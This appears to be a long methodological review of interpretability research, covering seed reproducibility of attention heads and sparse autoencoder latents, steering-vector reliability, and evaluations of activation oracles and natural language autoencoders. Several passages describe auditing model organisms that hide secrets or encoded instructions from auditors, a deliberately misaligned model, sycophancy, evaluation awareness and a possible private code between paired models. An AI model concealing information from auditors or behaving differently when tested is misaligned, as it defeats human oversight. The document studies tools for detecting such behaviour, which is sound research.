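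They then repeated the search for such heads in all nine seeds of the 14M model. The largest changes in attention again came at similar times, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who had studied only the main model could have reported, with good causal evidence, that the head is in layer 3, and been wrong about roughly half of the retrained models.

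Rivière and Trott also tested the heads on altered sentences. When the text read "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two candidate heads attended mainly to "of", so it was probably attending to whatever token came immediately before. When a verb indicated the meaning, as in "polished the case", almost entirely different heads responded. The 410M model had several heads that were robust to all of these changes, yet disabling such heads reduced the explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points more than disabling others. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function. A component can therefore respond to a wider range of inputs and still matter less to the model's performance.

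None of this applies to a researcher who only wants to understand one model. Trott also discusses the objection that automated tools will soon find the relevant components in every new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. He replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other. The objection seems right in practice, because rerunning an analysis on a new model is safer than assuming that it matches an old one. But it doesn't support claims about models that nobody has examined.

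### SAE latents across seeds and training budgets

With SAEs, repetition can start one step earlier, by retraining the SAE on an unchanged model. Paulo and Belrose first had to define what it means for a latent to recur, since two SAEs may list the same latents in a different order. They paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

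By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

Some of the latents that didn't recur had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that a second run would find the same latent. Similarly, an SAE's lack of a latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

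Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how reproducible each latent is. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the SAE's starting weights, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained each latent. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run.

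That is much higher than the 42% on Pythia. Both teams found that forcing latents into one-to-one pairs makes little difference, so the gap must come from other differences between the studies. The SAEs were trained on different models and on different parts of those models, the GPT-2 dictionary was half the size, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. The share of reproducible latents is hard to interpret without these details.

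The type of SAE also matters. These are three of the GPT-2 results at similar sparsity:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs worst, so a stable dictionary isn't necessarily better. Longer training doesn't eliminate instability either. For the TopK SAE, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

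SAEs can also perform similarly with different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, across three language models and four types of SAE. Reconstruction was often close to the reference's and sparse probing performance was broadly similar, but the latents agreed much less under Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

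Even these figures may overestimate what a fresh run would find. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example matched pairs, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With independent starting weights, the chance of this is at most 1 in 16,000 for a given pair. The SAEs therefore probably started from the same weights, and changing the seed as well as the data would probably reduce the overlap. In Trott's terms, the SAEs correspond in function much more than in configuration, which is enough for someone who only needs good reconstruction but not for someone who wants to publish a finding about a particular latent.

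### Probes, SAE latents and steering vectors on new data

A latent or probe can survive retraining and still fail on texts of a new kind. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with answerability, meaning whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They searched the public SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about text passages. They also trained a linear probe on the same 2,000 examples. Then they applied both to four other datasets:

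- IDK, with more questions about short passages.
- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about passages.
- Equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value.
- Questions about a person's age, where the name belongs either to a famous actor or to nobody in particular.

On SQuAD, the best latents at layer 31 reached about 0.8 accuracy and the probe about 0.9. On new data, the results depended heavily on the dataset. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK. The latents did badly on BoolQ. On the celebrity questions, the probe did badly and some latents did considerably better. Retraining the probe on different samples of SQuAD also greatly changed its accuracy on the other datasets, so a good transfer result from one training run may be luck.

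When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy for each one, but these weren't the latents that the search on SQuAD had picked. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. The failure was therefore at least partly due to how they selected latents, which also proved important for steering on AxBench.

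The five datasets also may not test one concept. Recognising a famous name and noticing an undefined variable may have little in common inside the model, even though people call both answerability. If so, we shouldn't expect one latent to cover both, and poor transfer could result from grouping them under one label as much as from a flaw in the SAE. Poor transfer is still a problem for anyone who needs an answerability detector, whatever the cause.

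The experiment also shows how easily a weak test can suggest generality. The latents and the probe were insensitive to five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt, but these detectors failed on some of the other datasets. They would have looked robust in a paper that tested only the rewordings. Tests of probes on much longer texts and on new models raise similar problems.

For steering, the standard reference is still Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about behaviours and personality traits, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each dataset they computed a difference-in-means vector $v$ and added $\lambda v$ to the activations, with seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. At each value they measured

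$$m = \text{logit}(\text{desired answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{other answer})$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. The slope of $m$ against $\lambda$ is the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model the wrong way.

Earlier work had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues computed the slope for each input and found that, on several datasets, almost half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction. An average can hide this. If 55% of inputs have a slope of +2 and 45% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, and the vector seems to work.

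Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. Many vectors worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter worked better differed between datasets. The team had randomised the letters in the training data, but this wasn't enough to make the vectors represent only the intended behaviour.

They then added instructions to the prompts telling the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones, but less well on average. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward, since people usually want steering for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

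Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama did tend to be easy to steer in Qwen. The 40 datasets provide strong evidence that steerability varies between behaviours, but with only two models, the evidence that the pattern holds across models is much weaker.

Later work made this unreliability more predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the activations used to compute a vector that correlate with how well it steers. One is directional agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between the positive and negative activations for example $i$, and $v$ is the average of all the $d_i$, then

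$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

Researchers can predict which behaviours a steering vector will fail on from two properties they can compute before steering. The first is how closely the individual activation differences agree in direction, since their average represents few of them well when they point in many directions. The second is how clearly the positive and negative activations form separate clusters. These predictions are more useful than a general verdict on whether steering works, although a correlation doesn't guarantee the result for any particular behaviour.

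### What four successes can rule out

Papers often support a claim about language models in general with results from three or four models. Suppose a finding fails in a share $q$ of all the models somebody cares about, and a researcher tests $n$ of them, drawn independently and at random. The chance that the finding holds in every one is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that is still compatible with $n$ successes at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

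$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For four models, $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$, so four successes out of four are compatible with failure in up to 53% of models.

| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may well be much lower. A single failure raises the limit considerably, to about 75% for three successes out of four. The same arithmetic applies to tasks and datasets. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles matched or beat rival white-box methods on four auditing tasks, but even if those tasks were a random sample, the oracles could still do worse than those methods on up to 53% of such tasks.

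The formula assumes independent draws, but models from one family are not independent. They usually share training data, a tokenizer, an architecture and many choices by the same developers, so whatever makes a finding hold in one is likely to be present in the others. If Trott's 36 Pythia models were independent draws from all language models, 36 successes would reduce the limit to 8%. At the opposite extreme, if models of one family always succeed or fail together, the 36 successes count as one and the limit is 95%.

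A standard approximation for clustered samples covers the cases in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two models in the same family, $n$ models from one family are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody knows $\rho$ for most findings, but with an invented value of 0.8, four models are worth 1.18 and 36 models are worth 1.24. The extra 32 models tell us a lot about Pythia and almost nothing about other families. One model from each of four families would be better evidence for a claim about language models in general. Even those wouldn't be fully independent, since developers train on much of the same web text, or a random sample, since developers build models for their own research or commercial purposes.

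SAEs can also agree because of a shared cause that is easy to miss, such as a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's large public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another group match latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

Few teams can test 59 independent models, so a reason to expect the finding in other models is valuable. Trott argues that tracking earlier tokens obviously helps predict the next one, so many models should develop heads that do it. An argument like this can justify more confidence than four successes alone. But it is easy to make up after seeing the results, so it is most convincing when the researcher uses it to predict results in a new family of models.

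### Stating the scope

The safest way to state a claim's scope is to build it from the experiments. For each thing that varied, the researcher reports how many values they tested, how they chose them, and in how many the result held. Whatever stayed fixed becomes a limit on the claim. For Trott's study, this might give:

> Across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14M to 410M parameters), the strongest previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, but the layer of the strongest heads varied between seeds and sizes. All the models had the same training data, and the test texts were English stories. We did not test other model families, larger models or the heads' effect on predictions.

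A sample size should count the units that the claim generalizes over. Tan and colleagues tested thousands of prompts, but their sample size is 40 for a claim about behaviours and two for a claim about models. Combinations, such as seeds within each model, also need their own count. If a team tests ten seeds on one model and one seed on each of five others, it has measured variation between seeds in only one model.

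Papers should report individual results alongside any average over datasets or models, because an average of 0.8 over five datasets could mean 0.8 on each or 0.95 on four and 0.2 on the fifth. Someone whose data resembles the fifth dataset needs to know which of these is true.

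## Ablations and re-tests as evidence for a training recipe

Ablations and re-tests both provide evidence about whether one training recipe is better than another. In an ablation, researchers change one part of the recipe, retrain, and see whether the score changes. In a re-test, other people try the trained method on tasks that its developers didn't choose. Activation oracles are a good main case because they have had both since December 2025. The ablations look encouraging, but most of the re-tests don't.

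### The December 2025 recipe

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples (65 million tokens) of three types:

| Data | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens before or after the activations it receives |

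A system prompt is the text in which a developer tells a chat model how to behave. Context prediction needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples of it.

Karvonen and colleagues took activations from three depths of the model under study (25%, 50% and 75% of its layers) and added them to the oracle's own activations. Earlier work had replaced the oracle's activations instead. When they tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholder tokens grew about 100,000-fold during training.

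They used this recipe for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the fourth model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, they departed from it by replacing activations, training every weight instead of a LoRA adapter, using a single layer, and predicting only earlier tokens. The Haiku results therefore support the general idea of training on varied questions more than they support this recipe.

Three of the four main tests involve secrets. In Taboo, a secret-word game, the oracle scored 21%, against 4% for the best rival interpretability method. In the secret side constraint task, a Llama model receives an extra instruction in encoded form, obeys it, and refuses to reveal it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best rival method. In the third test, the secret is the user's gender.

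In the fourth test, an auditing agent has to work out what kind of bad advice a model was trained to give. The agent averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, whether it used the oracle or a rival method based on activations. A score of 2 means it named the right subject, such as medicine, but didn't notice that the advice was harmful. The oracles matched or beat every rival on three of the four tests, but on this one the oracle and the activation-based rival tied at a low score.

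The oracles don't seem to have been tuned more than the rival methods. The rival scores on the secret-keeping models came from the team that built those models, which used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps. For the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per task and chose between them using validation prompts.

### More data or more varied data

The team tested the training mixture by comparing an untrained model with oracles trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on all three types. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two. But each step also added examples, from 64,000 to 400,000 to a million, so the improvement could have come from the amount of data alone.

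A further ablation on Qwen3-8B partly separates the two:

| Mixture | Examples | Share that is context prediction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and classification | 400,000 | 0% |
| All three types, cut down | 400,000 | 60% |
| All three types, in full | 1,000,000 | 60% |

At 400,000 examples, the mixture with all three types did better on most metrics, although it had only 160,000 supervised questions. Variety therefore seems to help when the number of examples is fixed. The full million did best overall, so adding more examples in the same mix also helps.

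The separation is only partial because the experiment added one specific task. Context prediction may be better training data than the other two types, in which case variety contributed little to the result. A run on 400,000 examples of context prediction alone would help settle this. The team also matched the two smaller runs by number of examples, not tokens, and tested only one model.

The choice of learning rate (the size of each training step) could have distorted the comparison. On the user-gender task, the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% with its best learning rate and 65% with its second best, while the oracle trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to the learning rate. Someone who tried only the second-best rate could have credited the new data with a 26-point gain that came from poor tuning of the old recipe.

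### Re-tests on realistic tasks

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks closer to what a safety researcher might need (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*). Most of the experiments used the 32-billion-parameter model.

The answers were often too vague to be wrong. A language-model judge classed 49.4% of 77 answers as generic. One typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem. When the oracle was specific, its details were often false. On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

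Correct answers were also hard to interpret because the oracle could produce them by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text the model had written. Suppose the model writes "modular arithmetic" just before it hesitates. An oracle that reconstructs those two words can answer that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, but so could anyone who read the text. The December recipe makes text inversion likely, since 60% of its examples train the oracle to predict nearby tokens.

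Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't help:

- **Number prediction.** The oracle has to give the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model writes it. It kept answering "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The team didn't check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates.
- **Sycophancy.** The model changes its answer to suit the user but never mentions the user in its reasoning. The oracle separated these cases from honest ones with an AUC of 0.60 at best. A probe reached 0.77, probably an overestimate, because the team scored it on its own training data.
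- **Missing information.** The model works on a puzzle that is either complete or lacks a necessary fact, and the oracle has to notice which.

The sycophancy result is uncertain because the test set had only twenty prompts, ten with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. If each prompt counts as one case, the AUC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.25, so the oracle could be useless or fairly good.

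The missing-information task has the best design of the three. The team picked neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from the model's work on a complete puzzle, then forced the model to write the same phrases while working on the incomplete version. The tokens in each pair were identical, but the prompts differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never named the missing fact. Jakkli and colleagues report no probe for this task, though, so the activations at these phrases may not contain the information, in which case no oracle could succeed.

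They also asked the oracle why the model was about to backtrack, at 2,300 points where it then did. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. The figure fell to about 5% after the team removed answers that a language model could work out from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and kept the words at the test point the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of these cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before the test point.

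An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, since it is a language model. Qwen3 models know about topics that the Chinese government censors but avoid discussing them. The oracle, when asked about such conversations, detected censorship in five of nine tests with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine tests are too few to show that activations make the oracle worse, but they do show that it can get this task right without them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check and using tasks that control for text inversion.

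Some results were positive. When the team steered a model very weakly towards pirate talk, its text hardly changed and a language model reading it did not detect the steering, but the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure. Text inversion can't easily explain that. However, the oracle's sensitivity to weak steering may explain the December results. Training a model to keep a secret may add a similar constant push to its activations, and a tool that is good at detecting such a push would do well on secret-keeping models without being good at much else. The oracle also chose the right one of four reasons for a change of mind 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model given only the tokens at that point, a difference of about three answers on 15 questions.

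This evidence is compatible with the 21% on Taboo, but it counts against the word "general-purpose" because it shows how much worse the same oracles can do on tasks their developers didn't pick.

### Oracles trained without a clean base model

In all of the December tests, the oracle learned from a model without the secret and then examined a copy trained to keep one. An auditor with a suspicious new model may have no clean version for the oracle to learn from.

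Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported a test of this in a forum post. They used small OLMo 2 models with one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines, and had seven variants for each quirk. They trained one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model, and one from a clean model, and had each oracle examine the variants.

The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the clean oracle at finding the food quirk but about as good at finding the submarine quirk. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training from a quirky model produces a bad oracle in general.

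Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same with Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B. For models trained purely on Taboo data to give helpful hints, the clean oracle named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained from a model with a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained from a model with the same word did so 35% of the time. A linear probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them, but they didn't output it. For models trained to refuse instead of hint, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

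Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Roughly, an activation for a prompt $x$ is a sum

$$a(x) = m + q(x) + t(x)$$

where $m$ is the model's average activation, $q(x)$ is the trace of the quirk, and $t(x)$ is the content of the prompt. The training answers are only ever about $t(x)$. If the quirk is present in every training example and no answer mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore $q(x)$ just as it ignores $m$. An oracle trained on a clean model never learns this, so it can still report the quirk when it meets it later. They offer this as an intuition, not a tested theory.

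They also point out that they studied the worst case, in which the base model fully shows the quirk. Real quirks may develop gradually during training. Even so, a clean base model turns out to be part of the December recipe, and the original ablations didn't test it.

The 94% also shows that scores on tasks with the same name may not be comparable. The score on "Taboo" was only 21% in the December paper, which used a different language model, different prompts, and secret-keeping models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat. A new recipe that scored 60% on "Taboo" could be much better or much worse than the old one, depending on the version of the task.

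### The June 2026 recipe, one change at a time

Bauer and colleagues set out to fix the vagueness and the made-up details. Their team includes Karvonen, who led the December work, and Nanda, who co-wrote the March re-test. They retrained the December recipe on Qwen3-8B and measured several changes separately on their own benchmark, AObench:

| Change to the December recipe | AObench score | Gain |
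|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | – |
| New question-and-answer data | 0.310 | +0.066 |
| Context prediction on the model's own reasoning | 0.274 | +0.030 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of 18 | 0.269 | +0.025 |
| All changes, with five layers and stronger injection | 0.435 | +0.191 |

The new questions replace the ones about system prompts. A language model reads a piece of Qwen's reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This design discourages text inversion through the training data. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the old questions were often about details that the activations didn't contain, and training on such questions would teach an oracle to guess.

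The next change, having the oracle predict the model's own text rather than web pages, follows similar reasoning. An oracle may need only the earlier text to predict how a web page continues, but the model's internal state should help it predict what the model itself will write. The measured gain was small. Feeding in five neighbouring layers at once (21 to 25) improved the results more than moving to layer 22 alone. Finally, the team doubled the injection strength, making the added vector twice as long as the oracle's own activation. This barely changed the average, but the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 79% to 85%.

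Every run used 50 million tokens and the same learning rate, so longer training can't explain the gains. The separate data and layer tests used three seeds each. Under the rule from Chanin's audit, averages over three seeds must differ by about 2.27 standard deviations. The 0.066 gain from the new questions passes if the standard deviation between seeds is below 0.029, but the 0.030 gain from the new context-prediction text passes only if it is below 0.013. The evidence for the new questions is therefore more robust.

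Those two changes also overlap, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, because both draw on the model's own reasoning. If their effects were independent, a run with only these two changes should score about $0.244 + 0.066 + 0.030 = 0.340$. If it scored lower, the gap would measure the overlap. The new question set combines a different source of text, a different style of question and a newer model to write the questions, so the ablation shows that it is a better dataset but not which of these properties made it better.

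The team swept layers and injection strengths on AObench, the same eleven-task benchmark they used for the final score, so 0.435 is partly a validation result. Several of the tasks are about reasoning traces, which the new training data resembles more than the old data did. That isn't unfair in itself, since many users want to study reasoning traces. The gains also appear on most tasks and don't depend on any single one. Still, results on a benchmark that somebody else designed would be better evidence.

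The team calls the capability improvements "marginal", even though the AObench average rose 78%. Both can be true because the average combines what an oracle can find out with how it answers. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and answers can become more specific without the oracle extracting anything new. The team also trained oracles narrowly on some hard tasks, and these matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. "Marginal" therefore seems about right for what the oracle can detect, but too modest for how usable its answers are.

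One AObench task gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ, much like the March test in which 53 of 54 verdicts were unchanged. The new recipe improved substantially on this task, which is good evidence against pure text inversion. However, the team reports in a footnote that a model they trained early in the project on the same objective, but with the preceding text in place of activations, performed similarly. They were too unsure of this run to offer it as strong evidence. If the result holds up on all tasks, they accept that oracles would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text, though oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information.

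### How accuracy of 0.50 can coexist with an AUC of 0.83

On a sycophancy task, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83 for the same December oracle. The oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. But behind each answer is a score,

$$s = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})$$

and the oracle answers "Yes" only if $s$ is above zero. Take eight invented cases:

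| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −1, −2, −4, −6 |
| Honest | −3, −5, −7, −8 |

All eight scores are negative, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right in four of the eight cases. Yet when each sycophantic case is paired with each non-sycophantic one, the sycophantic case has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.81. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −4.5 would raise accuracy to 75%.

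Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on the user. This oracle is no use to someone who only reads its answers. A user with labelled examples can adjust the cut-off, but could also use those examples to train a probe.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a badly placed cut-off largely explains the near-chance results of March. That doesn't fit very well, because Jakkli and colleagues reported AUCs for sycophancy, and a badly placed cut-off can't lower an AUC computed from scores. The explanation works only if Jakkli and colleagues computed the AUCs from the yes-or-no answers instead, and they don't specify in their post which they used. The larger model, different prompts or the small test set could also account for the gap.

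Another June finding does weaken the March results. When the December oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its mind, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Jakkli and colleagues gave it only a few tokens on that kind of question.

### What a recipe claim needs

To claim that a recipe is better is to claim that the described changes caused the higher score. Each of these requirements rules out a different cause:

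| Requirement | What could otherwise explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Equal budget | The new version trained for longer or on more data |
| Equal tuning of the old recipe | A poor learning rate held the old version back |
| Single-change ablations | One change did all the work, and the others did nothing or some harm |
| Several seeds | The new version had a lucky run |
| Outside tests | The developers fitted the recipe to their own benchmark |
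| Controls for shortcuts | The method got better at something like text inversion |
| Released data and code | The developers' setup contains an error or an unreported detail |

Single-change ablations miss interactions between changes. Testing all 16 combinations of four changes with three seeds each takes 48 training runs. At roughly ten GPU-hours per run for an oracle on Qwen3-8B, the total is about 480 GPU-hours, which is feasible for some teams, but not with a 70-billion-parameter model. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to add each change alone to the old recipe and then remove each one alone from the new recipe. A change that helps in the first test but makes no difference in the second is redundant once the others are in place.

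Released models and code matter partly because they make the other checks possible. Jakkli and colleagues could publish their re-test about three months after the original paper because the oracles were public.

Researchers also adopt recipes that nobody has compared under these conditions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a third recipe, which feeds in every layer, trains for 22.6 million decoder tokens, starts with a learning rate ten times higher, and uses a different data mix. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) still uses the December 2025 recipe. Because the recipes differ in so many ways, it would be very hard to tell which difference caused a gap in results between two such papers.

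### A repair for TopK sparse autoencoders

The same requirements apply to SAEs. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a new training loss for TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each input. A latent may be active on a sentence but inactive on a paraphrase of it, and the new loss is meant to address this. The paper defines a latent's sensitivity as the share of cases in which it stays active.

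Their diagnosis is a good example of an ablation. To separate the effects of dictionary size and $k$, which practitioners often increase together, the team trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three sizes and three values of $k$, using three seeds for each. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. With a large $k$, many latents score close to the cut-off, and a small change in wording can push them below it.

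The new loss pairs each sentence with a paraphrase and penalises the SAE when a latent active on the original does not score higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cut-off. On the 148 pairs the team used to choose the loss and its settings, rare-latent sensitivity rose by 12.3 percentage points. On 1,712 pairs from new texts, it rose by 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. With five seeds per version, this gain is far larger than noise. Reconstruction barely changed.

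The comparison with rival losses is weaker. A simpler loss that rewards agreement between the two sets of active latents gained 7.1 points on the validation pairs, but Huang and colleagues don't report how it did on the new texts. They also chose the settings for their own loss from 16 combinations, which would inflate its lead if the rivals were tuned less.

It is also unclear whether the repair works on other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B, but with three seeds, neither change is distinguishable from zero.

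An SAE whose latents stayed active on every text would have perfect sensitivity, so Huang and colleagues compared true paraphrases with mismatched ones, which were unrelated to the original text. The share of latents that stayed active on true paraphrases rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between true and mismatched paraphrases only grew from 0.238 to 0.248. The share that stayed active on mismatched paraphrases therefore rose by 0.055, so most of the 0.065 improvement on true paraphrases isn't specific to meaning. The check seems to cover all active latents, so rare ones may behave differently. The team leaves open whether the repair makes SAEs more useful for interpretation.

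### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training to things that researchers can label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove most of this limit. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the explanation back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

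$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

This resembles an SAE, with a few paragraphs of text in place of a list of active latents.

In the first stage of training, both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to the chosen token. This stage is necessary because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, and it typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage is reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the text readable. Explained variance ends up between 0.6 and 0.8.

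Nothing in the loss requires the explanations to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues validated them in other ways:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.
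- When the model was writing a couplet, an explanation indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.
- Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects that it is in a test. The team checked instead that the explanations mention this more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.
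- Automated auditors with access to an NLA were better at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour than auditors with the baseline tools.

These checks could each have failed, which makes them better evidence than the reconstruction score. However, the team selected the case studies, so they show that NLAs can lead to true discoveries but don't establish how often that happens.

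Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that a reconstruction score isn't enough because a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A closely related method, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), provides some evidence for this. Its explanations picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. The two halves of a natural language autoencoder could also develop a private code, since they train together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore also scores explanations with an independent reconstructor.

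Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the recipe on three open models. The resulting explained variance, about 0.75, was close to that of the released NLAs. A language model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But 78% to 84% of the claims in the explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it, compared with 76% to 93% for the four released NLAs.

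These false details became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with explained variance at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 on the three models. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily correlate this strongly, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether these two must rise together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected training to reduce the false details, because removing true claims hurts reconstruction more than removing false ones, but they also found no decrease.

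The judge compares each claim with the source text, so it would count a true statement about something the model was thinking but hadn't written, such as an unspoken suspicion of being in a test, as unsupported. This limitation matters for this method, but it can't explain every unsupported claim. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

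The training code and several trained NLAs are public, but the original evaluation code isn't, so Lek and colleagues had to write their own evaluation. Others can therefore repeat the training more faithfully than the tests.

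## Checking in the publication record whether a claim is current

By June 2026, six months after the first activation oracle paper, other researchers had published a critical re-test and Bauer and colleagues had published a new training recipe. Anyone relying on a claim such as "best available" should therefore check for later work.

### Four dates and four searches

The check starts with four dates:

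- When the first version of the paper came out. Its authors can't have compared their method with anything newer unless they updated the paper.
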